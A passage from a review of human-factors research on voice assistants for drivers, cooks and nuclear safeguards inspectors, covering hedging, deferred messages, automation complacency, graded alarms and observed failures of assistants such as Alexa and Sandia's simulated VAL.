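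Still, the updates have an advantage that the experiment didn't measure, because each one works as an implicit confirmation. A driver who wanted Lukas Bergheim's brother can object on hearing "Lukas Bergheim" ten seconds in, before the assistant looks up the address and plans the route. If the assistant instead stays silent and then gives a long answer, the driver has to catch the wrong name among an address, a battery warning, a detour and a journey time. The scripted assistant never made such a mistake, so we don't know how many drivers would notice one.

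In interviews afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the assistant should say when it is uncertain or decide for itself. Kirmayr and colleagues report a clear consensus that it should ask when a request is ambiguous, however much the user trusts it. Most participants also wanted it to check before steps where a mistake would be serious, such as contacting someone or sending an email, and several wanted more detail when information was new to them. For a fast-food stop, participants were happy for it to pick the quicker option. These preferences are close to the decision formula, since they depend on the stakes as well as on confidence.

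Participants disagreed about whether updates should continue when music was playing or passengers were in the car, and many wanted a way to mute the updates. They also wanted the assistant to say less once it had proved reliable. That is reasonable for routine requests, but it would remove the updates when people are likely to be checking least.

### Shorter messages for busy drivers

People also want less detail when they are busy. Twelve volunteers followed spoken directions while remembering strings of numbers. Nine preferred detailed directions when the memory task was easy, and ten preferred brief ones when it was hard. Half also liked slower speech when it was hard, and eight valued repetition.

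The researchers then built a program that estimated a driver's load from eye and pulse sensors in a virtual-reality headset. It adjusted directions across five levels of detail, from the single word "Right" to a full sentence with street, distance and lane. It also set the speech to one of three speeds and controlled whether the message was repeated. Thirty people tried it in a simulated city. They steered more steadily with it than with directions in a fixed format, but the number of collisions didn't differ significantly. The researchers also reported faster responses, such as 1.60 seconds against 1.77 with a head-up display, but the test statistics they give are slightly too small for the usual standard of significance.

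A program can drop a street name from directions without making them wrong. But when it shortens an uncertain answer, it may cut the hedge first, so the busiest drivers, who get the shortest answers, would hear the most confident version. Developers who want short answers should therefore decide which words the program must keep. For example, "Exit 12, I think" is quicker to say than "Take exit 12, just after the bridge" and still conveys the doubt.

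### Waiting for a better moment

Fredriksson and colleagues cite observations that passengers paused, changed their tone or put off a topic when traffic became demanding. They also describe prototypes from the early 2010s that timed conversation to suit the driver's load or suspended it during critical manoeuvres. In most of these prototypes, a hidden person decided when to talk.

The most detailed recent evidence on postponing a message comes from *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026). In this study, 41 people rode in a simulated self-driving car in virtual reality while they watched the road, did a counting task on a phone or watched a video on the phone. One agent announced every event immediately. The other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, following a plan that the researchers had fixed in advance. In the counting task, the 20-second wait ended at a natural break.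 After each event, participants rated the agent from 1 to 7.

| Event and activity | What the selective agent did | Appropriate (always at once / selective) | Interrupting (always at once / selective) | Useful (always at once / selective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle, counting | Spoke at once | 6.1 / 6.1 | 1.9 / 2.5 | 5.9 / 5.9 |
| Later arrival time, counting | Waited 20 s | 4.2 / 5.2 | 4.0 / 2.6 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
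| Blocked drop-off point, video | Waited 20 s | 4.1 / 5.0 | 4.3 / 2.5 | 5.1 / 4.8 |
| Slight slowdown, video | Said nothing | 3.7 / 5.2 | 4.4 / 2.2 | 3.6 / 2.4 |
| Pedestrian crossing, watching road | Said nothing | 4.7 / 4.5 | 3.7 / 1.5 | 4.7 / 2.4 |
| Roadworks, watching road | Said nothing | 4.4 / 4.6 | 3.9 / 1.6 | 3.9 / 2.5 |

Participants found the delayed messages more appropriate and less interrupting than immediate ones, and about as useful. In terms of the earlier deferral formula, the messages kept nearly all their value, at least over a 20-second delay. Saying nothing also felt less interrupting, but it made the agent less useful, and participants considered it more appropriate only for the slight slowdown.

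For the emergency vehicle, both agents gave the same message at the same moment, yet participants rated the selective agent as slightly more interrupting, by 0.6 points. They may have judged each message partly by how talkative the agent had been before. Waiting lowered the ratings by two to three times as much, so that effect is unlikely to be a similar rating artifact. When participants rated each agent as a whole, they found the selective one less disruptive but not significantly more appropriate.

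In their comments, some participants took silence as a sign of restraint, while others disliked not knowing whether the car had noticed the event. One was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely". A driver who asks a question and hears nothing would have more reason to worry, because the assistant may not have heard. An assistant that defers its answer should briefly say so, for example, "I'll give you the details when you've parked."

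These results may not fully apply to drivers, because the participants were passengers who could look away from the road whenever they liked. Most were men, and none was older than 30. They had not asked for the messages, all of which were accurate. The researchers chose when to deliver the messages, so the experiment shows that good timing helps but not that an assistant can find a good moment. Hamid and colleagues cite earlier research in which interruptions in the middle of a task caused more errors and annoyance than interruptions between tasks. They also cite work showing that data from the car alone can't identify a good moment to speak, because the right moment also depends on the person and on what else they are doing.

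None of these experiments tested the longer delays that developers can already offer, such as holding back the detail until the car has stopped or sending it to a phone. Twenty seconds is too short to show how many drivers would come back to an answer an hour later. Waiting for the car to stop is also riskier than waiting for the driver to park, because a driver who receives text at a red light may still be reading when the light changes.

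Until someone tests this, a sensible rule is to defer only what doesn't affect the driver's next action. If a driver asks about a hotel, the assistant can leave the breakfast hours and the source for later. But if it isn't sure the booking can be cancelled, it should say so before the driver books. If it sent that caveat to the driver's phone instead, the driver would see it only after paying. If the caveat is too complicated to say while the car is moving, it is better to defer the booking too.

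### NHTSA's position on voice assistants

Developers in the United States have no federal guidance on any of this. NHTSA planned guidelines on driver distraction in three phases. In 2013, it issued voluntary guidelines for devices built into cars, and NHTSA (2016) proposed a second set for phones and other portable devices. Both dealt with looking and touching. The third phase was to cover voice, but Monk and colleagues report that NHTSA has yet to publish any guidelines for it. Researchers therefore apply the limits on glances to voice assistants, although an assistant can meet those limits and still take up much of a driver's attention.

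In a notice on 10 February 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on a planned study called "Distraction: Modern Voice Command Interfaces". According to PRIA's *Does Yelling at Your Car Distract?*, a summary of the notice, the agency wants 144 drivers, 24 for each of six systems (Android Auto, Apple CarPlay, Google Built-In and three carmakers' own systems). The study would measure lane keeping, glances, pupil size, heart rate and responses to a DRT like the one in Monk and colleagues' study. After receiving four comments, NHTSA announced that it would submit the plan to the Office of Management and Budget, which has to approve it.

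*CR Comments on Modern Voice Commands Research* (2026), filed in April by the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, supports the study but criticises its design. Drivers would do three tasks by both voice and touchscreen, and a fourth by voice only, but the notice describes no condition in which they just drive. The study could therefore show that voice is less distracting than a touchscreen, but not how distracting voice is. Consumer Reports also wants drivers to rate how demanding each task was, since a task can feel manageable even when the DRT indicates that it is demanding.

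Its third criticism is about errors. NHTSA plans to test people on systems they already know and to record their mistakes during training, before the measured drives. Consumer Reports points out that NHTSA itself found frequent errors with voice systems in earlier research and warned that error-free trials would not represent ordinary use. Repeating or correcting a failed command may itself be distracting, so the organisation wants the study to include it. This would make the results more realistic, but it would mainly add errors that drivers notice, such as a misheard name. If an assistant fluently gave the wrong opening hours and the driver accepted them, the trial would look like a success unless the researchers had checked the answer.

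## Experiments on reliance on imperfect aids

A driver who accepts the wrong opening hours is relying on an aid that is usually right, when checking it is hard. Psychologists began testing that situation in flight simulators in the early 1990s. Unlike most of the listening and driving studies, these experiments both gave people a second task and sometimes made the aid wrong. Most of the aids were displays or alarms, which gave much simpler advice than a voice assistant does. The experiments closest to the driver's situation were run by Sandia National Laboratories, where a simulated voice assistant helped people inspect seals on nuclear containers.

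### Why busy people stop checking

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while a program watched for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the program missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the program detected stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

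After about 20 minutes, people whose program had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose program's reliability kept changing. This is automation complacency, in which people poorly check an aid that is usually right, especially when they are busy. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of the program's reliability.

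Norby's participants had nothing else to do during the listening experiments, and they still accepted 34% of the wrong answers after hearing the most helpful kind of evidence. Parasuraman and colleagues' result suggests that the same people would accept more wrong answers while driving.

The effect of steady performance also matters for voice assistants, which answer everything in the same fluent manner, even if they are far more accurate about unit conversions than about how long cooked rice keeps. Users have few signs that reliability has dropped, and a hedge on the rice answer could provide one.

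Other work suggests that people check an aid least when they most need to. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* studied people whose only task was to classify ships with an aid's help. It proposes that busier people may stop tracking how well an aid performs and rely on their earlier impression. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sought an aid's help more often on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it, so bad advice could do more harm.

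In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. "Complacency" is a slightly unfair word for some of this, because someone with three tasks should spend less time on the one that a program mostly handles. But people seem to cut back too far. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people catch more failures when an aid is less reliable, yet even then they catch fewer than people who do the whole task by hand.

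### Missed events and wrong instructions

Researchers call it an omission error when a user misses a problem because the aid failed to mention it, and a commission error when a user follows an aid's instruction to do the wrong thing. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment measuring both that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They steered with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to press a button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an on-screen aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of the events and recommended a wrong response to another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right, so they could have caught every error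 by checking them.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a right instruction | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped overall, but students who had it missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for those without it. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (The discussion in Skitka's report puts their accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but the averages work out to 59%.)

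Each correct instruction from the aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points, while each failure lowered it by about 52. If those effects stayed the same, people would do worse with an aid that was right less than about 80% of the time than with no aid. The aid would have to be more accurate than that if its failures tended to occur on the events that mattered most.

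The students underestimated the aid's accuracy but still followed most of its wrong instructions. On average, they thought it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility tended to follow more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). A low trust rating in a survey is therefore poor evidence that users check what an assistant tells them.

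In a second experiment, Skitka's group tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. For half of them, the aid added the word "Verify" to every instruction. Neither this, nor having a partner, nor being told to check every instruction significantly affected either kind of error. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, on average 2.6 of six compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. In a later review, however, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent these errors.

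The "Verify" prompt is much like ending every answer with "please double-check this." Because it appears every time, it doesn't help a busy person decide what to check. Kim and colleagues' randomly placed hedges did make people warier, but those people answered only eight questions and weren't steering at the same time.

### Doubts about the laboratory findings

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people relied too much on an AI's advice and four that didn't. Five of the nine used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who judged matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no over-reliance gave experts tasks that suited them. When experts did over-rely on the AI in realistic tasks, the effect was much weaker. The survey suggests that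 much of the over-reliance comes from participants who have no incentive to check the advice.

A cook feeding a family has an incentive to get the answer right, but motivation doesn't supply knowledge, and people often ask an assistant because they don't know the answer. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier visual-search experiments at Sandia in which wrong advice from a simulated image-recognition model hurt novices more than experts.

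Those experiments also show that a better aid can be harder to supervise. People were right 79% of the time without help. With help from models that were right between 50% and 95% of the time, their overall accuracy rose with the model's accuracy, but the share of its errors that they corrected fell. They were also less likely to notice when a model missed a target than when it reported one that wasn't there.

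Suppose an assistant gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and its users catch 60% of the errors, so eight get through. A better assistant gets five wrong, and its users catch only 20% of the errors, so four get through. Users are better off with the second assistant, but they can no longer count on noticing when it is wrong.

The share of the task that an aid performs may also matter. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues found that as automation takes over more of a task, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people cope less well when the automation fails. By that reasoning, a cook who is told "The chicken is done" is less prepared for an error than one who is told which temperature to look for.

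Some related findings have held up less well. Researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA expected people's minds to wander more when automation was reliable, but *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports that reliability made no difference, though they tested only 16 people. *Trust in automation. Part II*, in FORRT's atlas of replications, records a failed attempt by Lee and colleagues in 2021 to replicate a classic experiment on how people come to trust automation. Neither result contradicts Parasuraman and colleagues' finding that busy people miss an aid's failures, but they suggest caution about explanations based on boredom or trust. A simpler explanation, that people are attending to something else, fits the evidence at least as well.

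### What false alarms do to later warnings

A hedge resembles a warning because it marks an answer as needing more care than the others. Alarm researchers have found that people respond more slowly, or stop responding, after many false alarms. If an alarm often misses problems, people stop assuming that all is well when it is silent and keep checking for themselves, which takes attention from their other tasks.

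Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared the effects of false alarms and misses in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). Thirty-two students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an imperfect aid. An aid prone to false alarms hurt performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms made students less willing to respond to alarms and to trust the aid when it was quiet, whereas misses seemed to affect only their trust in the aid when it was quiet.

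People also seem to respond to alarms about as often as they expect them to be true. In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that about nine in ten people did this, so someone who thought a quarter of alarms were real answered about a quarter of them. This habit, called probability matching, is a poor strategy. People should answer every alarm when a missed one would be a disaster and responding is easy, and ignore them all when a miss would hardly matter.

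False alarms are hard to avoid when problems are rare. For example, an assistant that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly might hedge on three of its five wrong answers and 19 of its 95 right ones. Users would then see 22 hedges, 19 of them on right answers, and would likely conclude that "probably" means very little.

Users may reach that conclusion even sooner than the numbers justify, because many wrong answers do no visible harm. A cook who ignores a hedge about old tomato sauce and doesn't fall ill can't tell whether the advice was right or they were lucky.

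### Warnings that state how likely they are

A graded alarm shows how likely it is that something is wrong. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms in *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988). Participants did a tracking task while judging whether sets of numbers on a display indicated a signal. A simulated monitoring system conveyed how likely a signal was, through colour or the wording of a synthetic voice. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks and didn't necessarily add to their attentional load.

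This is unusually direct support for using spoken hedges when the listener's attention is divided. But participants could look at the numbers and judge for themselves, which a driver can't do with a fact about a hotel.

Later results are mixed. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), found that people with a graded alarm trusted it more, followed it more often and did better on both of their tasks than people with an on-off alarm. When participants could also check an alarm against the underlying data, they did better on the alarm task with either kind. Checking hurt their other task only when they had the on-off alarm. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested student pilots on traffic alerts and found no benefit from three levels of alert over two.

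The case for grading an assistant's hedges depends on whether users adjust their checking to each level. Suppose the assistant that is wrong on five answers in 100 can tell strong doubt from mild doubt. It strongly doubts six answers, of which two are wrong, and mildly doubts 16, of which one is wrong. It has no doubt about the other 78, of which two are wrong. If users match probabilities, as most people did in Bliss and colleagues' experiment, they check a third of the hedged answers when a third of the hedges turn out to be warranted. The results for three ways of hedging are as follows.

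| What the assistant hedges | Hedges heard | Checks made | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong doubts only | 6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Strong and mild doubts, in the same words | 22 | 3 | 0.41 |
| Strong and mild doubts, in different words | 22 | 3 | 0.73 |

When mild hedges use the same words as strong ones, users check more often but catch fewer errors, because most of their checks go to answers that were fine. Wording the mild hedges differently avoids this problem, but users then catch only 0.06 more errors than when only strong doubts are hedged, in exchange for hearing 16 more hedges and making one more check. With the earlier losses of 0.1 for hearing a hedge and 0.2 for an easy check, mild hedges are worth including only if a wrong answer loses about 29 or more, which is a greater loss than that from undercooked chicken.

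These numbers are invented, and real users may not match probabilities so neatly. Still, they suggest that an assistant talking to busy people should hedge only on the small share of its answers that are much more likely than usual to be wrong, and leave out milder doubts unless the stakes are very high. When the stakes are that high, it shouldn't depend on a hedge. The cook needs to use a thermometer however sure the assistant is, so the assistant should say so every time.

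A drawback of hedging less is that users come to treat unhedged answers as safe. In the example, two wrong answers are unhedged under all three policies. A user who has learned that "I'm not sure" is a useful warning has good reason to check unhedged answers less, and will probably miss both errors.

### VAL, a voice assistant for nuclear inspectors

Sandia, a US national laboratory, tested spoken warnings on a task with some of these features. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency seal containers of nuclear material and check on later visits whether anyone has opened them. They work with their hands, often in noisy places and while wearing protective equipment, so a voice assistant could be useful. *Is this nuclear material secure?* (Divis, Coram and colleagues, 2024) describes a baseline study of a simulated assistant called VAL. *Trust Factors in Voice User Interfaces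 for International Nuclear Safeguards Inspectors* (Coram, Divis and colleagues, 2024) then reported what happened when VAL gave explanations.

In each of 75 trials, participants saw a picture of a seal and heard VAL read out its number and say whether it showed signs of tampering or normal wear. They then chose to keep or replace the seal. VAL was right about tampering 80% of the time.

| VAL's report | Seal had been tampered with | Seal was sound |
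|---|---|---|
| "Signs of tamper" (30 trials) | 20 | 10 |
| "Normal wear and tear" (45 trials) | 5 | 40 |

VAL was right 80% of the time overall, but its reports of tampering were much less reliable than its reports of normal wear. It was right in 20 of 30 reports of tampering (67%) and 40 of 45 reports of normal wear (89%). The five cases of tampering it missed were more serious for an inspector than the ten false alarms, since they would leave an opened container looking secure.

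VAL also swapped digits in the numbers of eight of the 40 seals it correctly reported as showing normal wear. Participants were supposed to replace those eight seals too. Always following VAL would therefore have led to the right decision in 52 of the 75 trials, or 69%.

In one experiment with 158 people, some heard how confident VAL was, either in words ("medium confidence"), in steps of 5% ("65%"), or to a tenth of a percent ("64.9%"), depending on their group. In another experiment with 237 people, some heard where the damage was, either roughly ("on the front") or precisely ("on the front lower left"). VAL added these details only when it reported tampering.

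Overall, participants went along with VAL in about a third of the trials where it was wrong about tampering. Those who heard its confidence figure did so less often and dismissed false alarms faster. Coram and colleagues report no matching drop in compliance when VAL was right. This is encouraging because the figure seems to have helped people detect errors without slowing them down.

People could act on the doubt because they had the seal in front of them. Two experiments from 2020, which the Inclusive Design Research Centre summarises, are consistent with this. Confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in an AI but didn't improve decisions on their own, which may also depend on whether people know something the AI doesn't. A driver who hears that an assistant is 65% confident about an exit usually has no such knowledge.

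By contrast, when VAL named the location of the damage, people rated it as slightly more trustworthy and reliable, and took longer to go along with a wrong report. They may have spent the extra time searching that spot. But they weren't reported to reject more of VAL's errors, so the explanation made VAL more appealing without clearly improving decisions.

### Confidence in one answer and errors in another

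Participants often failed to notice the wrong seal numbers, and those who heard VAL's confidence or the location of the damage in other trials missed more of them. Extra words in the report can't have distracted them from the number, because VAL misread numbers only when it correctly reported normal wear, and it never gave its confidence or a location with those reports. All groups therefore heard exactly the same sentences in those trials.

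The extra details in other trials seem to have changed what people were listening for. Someone who keeps hearing how sure VAL is about tampering learns to focus on tampering and pays less attention to whether VAL has read the right seal. Coram and colleagues recommend protecting such secondary checks when an assistant strongly emphasises the main task.

This weakens the earlier suggestion that an assistant repeat the key word in its answer so that users can catch a mishearing. VAL similarly read out the seal number, but people often accepted a wrong one, especially when VAL also expressed doubt about something else. Swapped digits are harder to catch than "opened" for "unopened". But when a mistaken identity would matter, as with a medicine or the recipient of a message, asking the user to confirm it separately is safer than repeating the word and then hedging.

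How precisely the confidence was stated made no significant difference, so "medium confidence" worked about as well as "64.9%". With roughly 40 people at each level of precision, the experiment could have missed a small effect. But most participants preferred words or round figures, which are also quicker to say, so there is little reason to read out decimals.

Sandia's examples of VAL's confidence figures lie between 65% and 70%, close to the 67% of its tampering reports that were correct. That match depends on how common tampering is. A third of the seals in the experiment had been tampered with, but real inspectors presumably see far fewer. If the rate were one in 100, then among 1,000 seals VAL would correctly flag eight of the ten bad ones and wrongly flag 198 of the 990 good ones. Only about 4% of its alarms would be correct, so a stated confidence of 67% would be far too high. Conversely,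 a developer who calibrates an assistant on a test full of hard questions could make it underconfident on everyday ones and teach users to ignore its hedges.

The participants were also not inspectors. Sandia recruited them through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and paid them $6 plus 3 cents for each correct decision. Always following VAL would have earned a bonus of $1.56 and a perfect score $2.25, so careful checking could add at most 69 cents. The participants were fluent English speakers in the United States working at a computer, so they avoided much of what makes inspections hard, including industrial noise, jet lag and working in a second language. Inspectors would probably be better at spotting tampering and have more reason to look for it. But noise and fatigue could make them more likely to miss a spoken number or a hedge, and the experiments do not show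 which effect would be larger.

### Suggesting a second measurement

In a later version of the seal task, VAL also expressed low confidence by suggesting a remeasurement, with the message "Signs of tamper. Re-run suggested". *Second Chances* (Howell, Divis and colleagues, 2026) compared groups for whom VAL suggested a remeasurement, required one, or never mentioned it.

People who heard suggestions trusted VAL more and were better at recognising sound seals that VAL had correctly reported as sound. But they took longer over false alarms, which a spoken confidence figure had helped people dismiss faster. A suggestion may prompt a more careful look, which is more useful at a workbench than in traffic. The reported gain in accuracy was for sound seals, so it isn't evidence that suggestions help people catch tampering that VAL missed.

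In *Trust in a Safeguards Voice User Interface*, an earlier presentation of this work, Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2024) observed that people prefer options to requirements, even when they behave the same way with both. That favours saying "You may want to check the label" over refusing to continue until the user has checked it. But to make an optional check, the user still needs a free hand and a moment to spare, and Sandia's participants had both.

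Sandia's other task comes closer to a voice-only setting. VAL read out measurements of nuclear material from a remote detector, and participants compared them with a list of declared values on a screen. Gastelum and colleagues point out that people had to both rely on and question information they couldn't confirm by eye. In the seal task, people could mostly ignore VAL and still do reasonably well by looking.

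In *Second Chances*, some participants could never remeasure and others always could. In a third condition, VAL suggested remeasuring when a reading was close to the edge of the acceptable range or far outside it. Sandia didn't test required remeasurement in this experiment. People responded faster and complied more often when VAL recommended remeasuring. Most reported about the same trust in every condition, and those who noticed a difference preferred the suggestions. Higher compliance is welcome only if the advice is good, and a quick second reading does far less harm than missing diverted material.

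Sandia also had VAL mention a container's history, such as an earlier reading or whether the container was easy to measure. In the first results, this made no large difference to trust. An assistant that adds "this is usually a reliable source" may likewise take up a busy listener's attention with little benefit.

VAL's rule for when to suggest remeasuring would work well for other assistants. A small error matters near the edge of the acceptable range because it could change the decision, and a reading far outside the range may mean that something has gone wrong with the measurement. For other readings, a second measurement would rarely change the decision. For example, an assistant should suggest that a cook check another spot if the thermometer reads one degree above the safe temperature for chicken, but needn't if it reads fifteen degrees above.

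The second measurement also has to provide new evidence. A detector that counts radiation again gives a partly independent reading, so random errors are unlikely to repeat. But a language model that answers the same question twice may make the same mistake both times, and a cook who hears the same wrong storage time again will trust it more. An assistant that suggests a second check should therefore send the user to another source, such as the label on the jar.

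## Observed use and reported failures in kitchens, homes and field work

Cooks at home often don't have a free hand to check the label on a jar. Researchers who watch people in their own kitchens, or ask them what has gone wrong, can learn how they cope with real meals, habits and interruptions, but usually can't tell what caused a mistake or how often mistakes happen overall. The studies described here involved assistants much weaker than those of 2026, so the error rates reported are out of date, though the difficulty of following spoken instructions has probably changed less.

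### Following a recipe by voice

In *Rewriting the Script*, Hwang, Oza and colleagues (2023) watched 12 people cook dishes of their choice at home with Alexa, mostly on an Echo Dot speaker with no screen. Alexa read out each recipe one step at a time, with few changes to the written text. The researchers filmed the sessions, which lasted from 15 minutes to just over an hour, then interviewed the cooks and asked them to mark on a printout what Alexa should have said differently. Technical problems spoiled one recording, so several counts are out of 11.

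Cooks often didn't know where they were in the recipe. Five of the 11 missed the last step, unaware there was more to hear, though those steps were minor or easy to guess. Another cook waited about an hour for her cakes to cool before asking what came next, and Alexa replied, "While the cakes cool, make the buttercream." A cook who opens a jar before hearing "only if the jar was sealed" has the same problem, over seconds rather than an hour.

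Long steps were hard to remember. Every cook asked for at least one repeat, and the average was four in an eight-step recipe. The steps they asked to have repeated were on average ten words longer than the others, with about one more action and one more ingredient. A hedge ("I'm not sure, but") and a caveat ("only if the jar was sealed") can easily add ten words. But the longer steps also gave cooks more to do, so the extra words may not have caused all of the trouble.

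Quantities were missing from the steps because recipes usually give them once, in the ingredient list. One recipe listed a tablespoon each of butter, garlic and ginger, but its sixth step was just to melt the butter and add the other two. Seven of the 11 cooks had to ask for an amount. Alexa made this worse by skipping preparation notes and text in brackets, such as the "1 1/2 cups" after flour. It read out "5 eggs" but not "boiled", and no later step mentioned boiling them. The cook knew to boil them only because she had seen the list while shopping.

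Software that trims a recipe to make it easier to hear may remove the brackets and end notes where writers often put caveats. In one such case, a note on the web page advised storing the chicken and the yogurt sauce separately, but Alexa never read it out. The cook, who had made far more chicken than she expected and wanted to keep the leftovers, found the note on the printout after she had poured the sauce over everything.

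### Answers from outside the recipe

The cooks asked 71 questions, and Hwang and colleagues judged two thirds of the answers obviously unsuitable. Some were too absurd to do harm. For example, a cook who asked how much vinegar she needed heard medical advice on how much to take before a meal.

Alexa gave a more plausible answer when a cook asked how long to bake a cake. It recommended 30 to 35 minutes at 350°F, until golden. The recipe called for 35 to 40 minutes at 325°F, and the cake was red velvet, which doesn't turn golden. At other times Alexa named the website it was quoting, which at least let the cook know that the answer came from somewhere else, but it didn't name one here.

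The baking time was reasonable for an ordinary cake, so the assistant could be quite confident in it and had no reason to say "probably". Its mistake was to answer for cakes in general instead of the cook's recipe. It could have said, "Your recipe may differ, but most cakes take about half an hour", so that the cook knew the time might not apply and would check the recipe. Better still, the assistant could have checked the recipe first, as Hwang and colleagues recommend.

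Cooks also rarely stopped a bad answer. Only three tried to interrupt Alexa, and it didn't always respond. One who sat through a long irrelevant reply said, "I just have to ride this out." Developers therefore shouldn't assume that users will interrupt as soon as they hear something wrong.

### Checking by sight, smell or thermometer

Several cooks wanted a picture of what they were aiming for, such as the right thickness of cake batter or the look of fried chicken when it is done. Hwang and colleagues suggest that assistants describe such signs in words. Recipes already include many of these descriptions, such as frying garlic "until fragrant" or cooking tomatoes until they begin to burst. A cook can use them to tell when to stop even if the assistant gives the wrong time. Unlike "about five minutes" alone, they let a user with no screen and no free hand check the answer.

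The sign an assistant tells a cook to look for has to suit the risk, though. One of the researchers' examples is to cook chicken until it is no longer pink, but colour does not reliably show whether chicken is safe, so the assistant should tell the cook to use a thermometer. Cooks also disagree about which checks are worth hearing. One wished that Alexa had left out a tip to test hot oil by dropping in a breadcrumb and watching it sizzle.

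Hwang and colleagues propose eight ways to rewrite recipes for speech: summarise, tell cooks how far along they are, split long steps, add useful details, volunteer help, move time-sensitive steps earlier, repeat scattered information where cooks need it, and describe what they should see. Moving and repeating information would restore many of the lost caveats. Adding details is riskier. In the researchers' sample, the original recipe says to cook tomatoes until they begin to burst, and the rewritten version adds "about five minutes". That is a sensible guess, but a listener can't tell that it wasn't in the original recipe. The rewritten version still uses bursting as the main sign, which limits the harm if the guess is wrong.

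The researchers didn't test rewritten recipes on cooks, and nobody in the study cooked from a printed page for comparison. Some of the 12 participants might have run out of onions or started the buttercream late even with a printed recipe.

### How a definite answer hides a mistake

To study how people react to errors, Cuadra, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Look at Me When I Talk to You*, filmed the faces of 21 people as they asked Alexa simple questions in a laboratory. Of Alexa's 1,055 answers, 458 were wrong or failed to do what the person wanted. The researchers observed that the main source of confusion was often how definite Alexa sounded, which made people take longer to notice its mistakes.

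This observation supports the case for hedging, since the delay arose in ordinary exchanges about things people had chosen to ask. But it is only an observation, because no one heard a hedged version of the same answers. Cuadra and colleagues also didn't report how long the delay was or separate definite wording from a definite tone of voice. The participants had nothing else to do, so someone watching a pan might take longer.

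Cuadra and colleagues hoped that an assistant with a camera could detect its own mistakes from the user's expression. They showed online workers silent clips of users and asked whether each user had got what they wanted. The workers were right 52.5% of the time, while answering "yes" to every clip would have scored 56.5%. Sound and sharper video might help, but on this evidence an assistant can't wait until a user looks confused before it expresses uncertainty.

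### Which failures cost trust

In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023), Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues collected 199 failures that 107 people remembered, and interviewed another 12 users. They then asked 268 people to imagine an assistant they had used making some of these mistakes. After each one, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the assistant could generally respond accurately. The table gives five of the 12 kinds of failure.

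| Kind of failure | Example from the collection | Confidence in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Took an ambiguous request the wrong way | Asked the age of the fighter Johnny Walker, it gave the founding date of the whisky company | 62.6 |
| Started up uninvited | It joined in a conference call | 57.9 |
| Gave wrong information | It said a restaurant was open until 1 a.m., but the restaurant closed at 11:30 p.m. | 44.0 |
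| Didn't respond when called | It ignored a request for a timer | 41.2 |
| Went on listening too long | The user gave up and turned off the lights by hand | 38.5 |

Participants lost more confidence in the assistant's ability when it listened too long than when it gave wrong information. They seem to have judged failures partly by the amount of time wasted. But wrong information did the most damage to their ratings of whether the assistant would avoid harming its users. A company that sets its priorities by what annoys people most could still fix slow responses before false answers.

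Collections of remembered failures and surveys of complaints also miss mistakes that nobody noticed. The person with the wrong closing time found out by driving to the restaurant, but many wrong answers do no visible harm. Hedges are supposed to alert users to these less visible mistakes.

In some failures, users could notice the mistake because the assistant repeated part of the request incorrectly. A user who asked for the temperature in Murrieta, California, heard the temperature in "Marietta, Georgia". Another asked Alexa or a similar assistant to multiply four numbers, and it repeated only three of them before giving the product. If the assistants had said only "65 degrees" or "69,498", both users could have accepted the answer. Inspectors' aids such as VAL show that people often miss a wrong detail in a repeated phrase, but these users had asked the questions themselves and knew what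 they expected to hear.

Trust often recovered without any apology or repair. People stopped using the assistant for the task that had failed, kept using it for music and other simple jobs, and later tried the failed task again. One interviewee, after seeing the assistant pick the wrong contact, went back to tapping names by hand. Someone might try again while walking to the car with keys in one hand. So people may return to a feature that has failed when they are too busy to check it. Playing songs correctly is also poor evidence that the assistant will call the right person.

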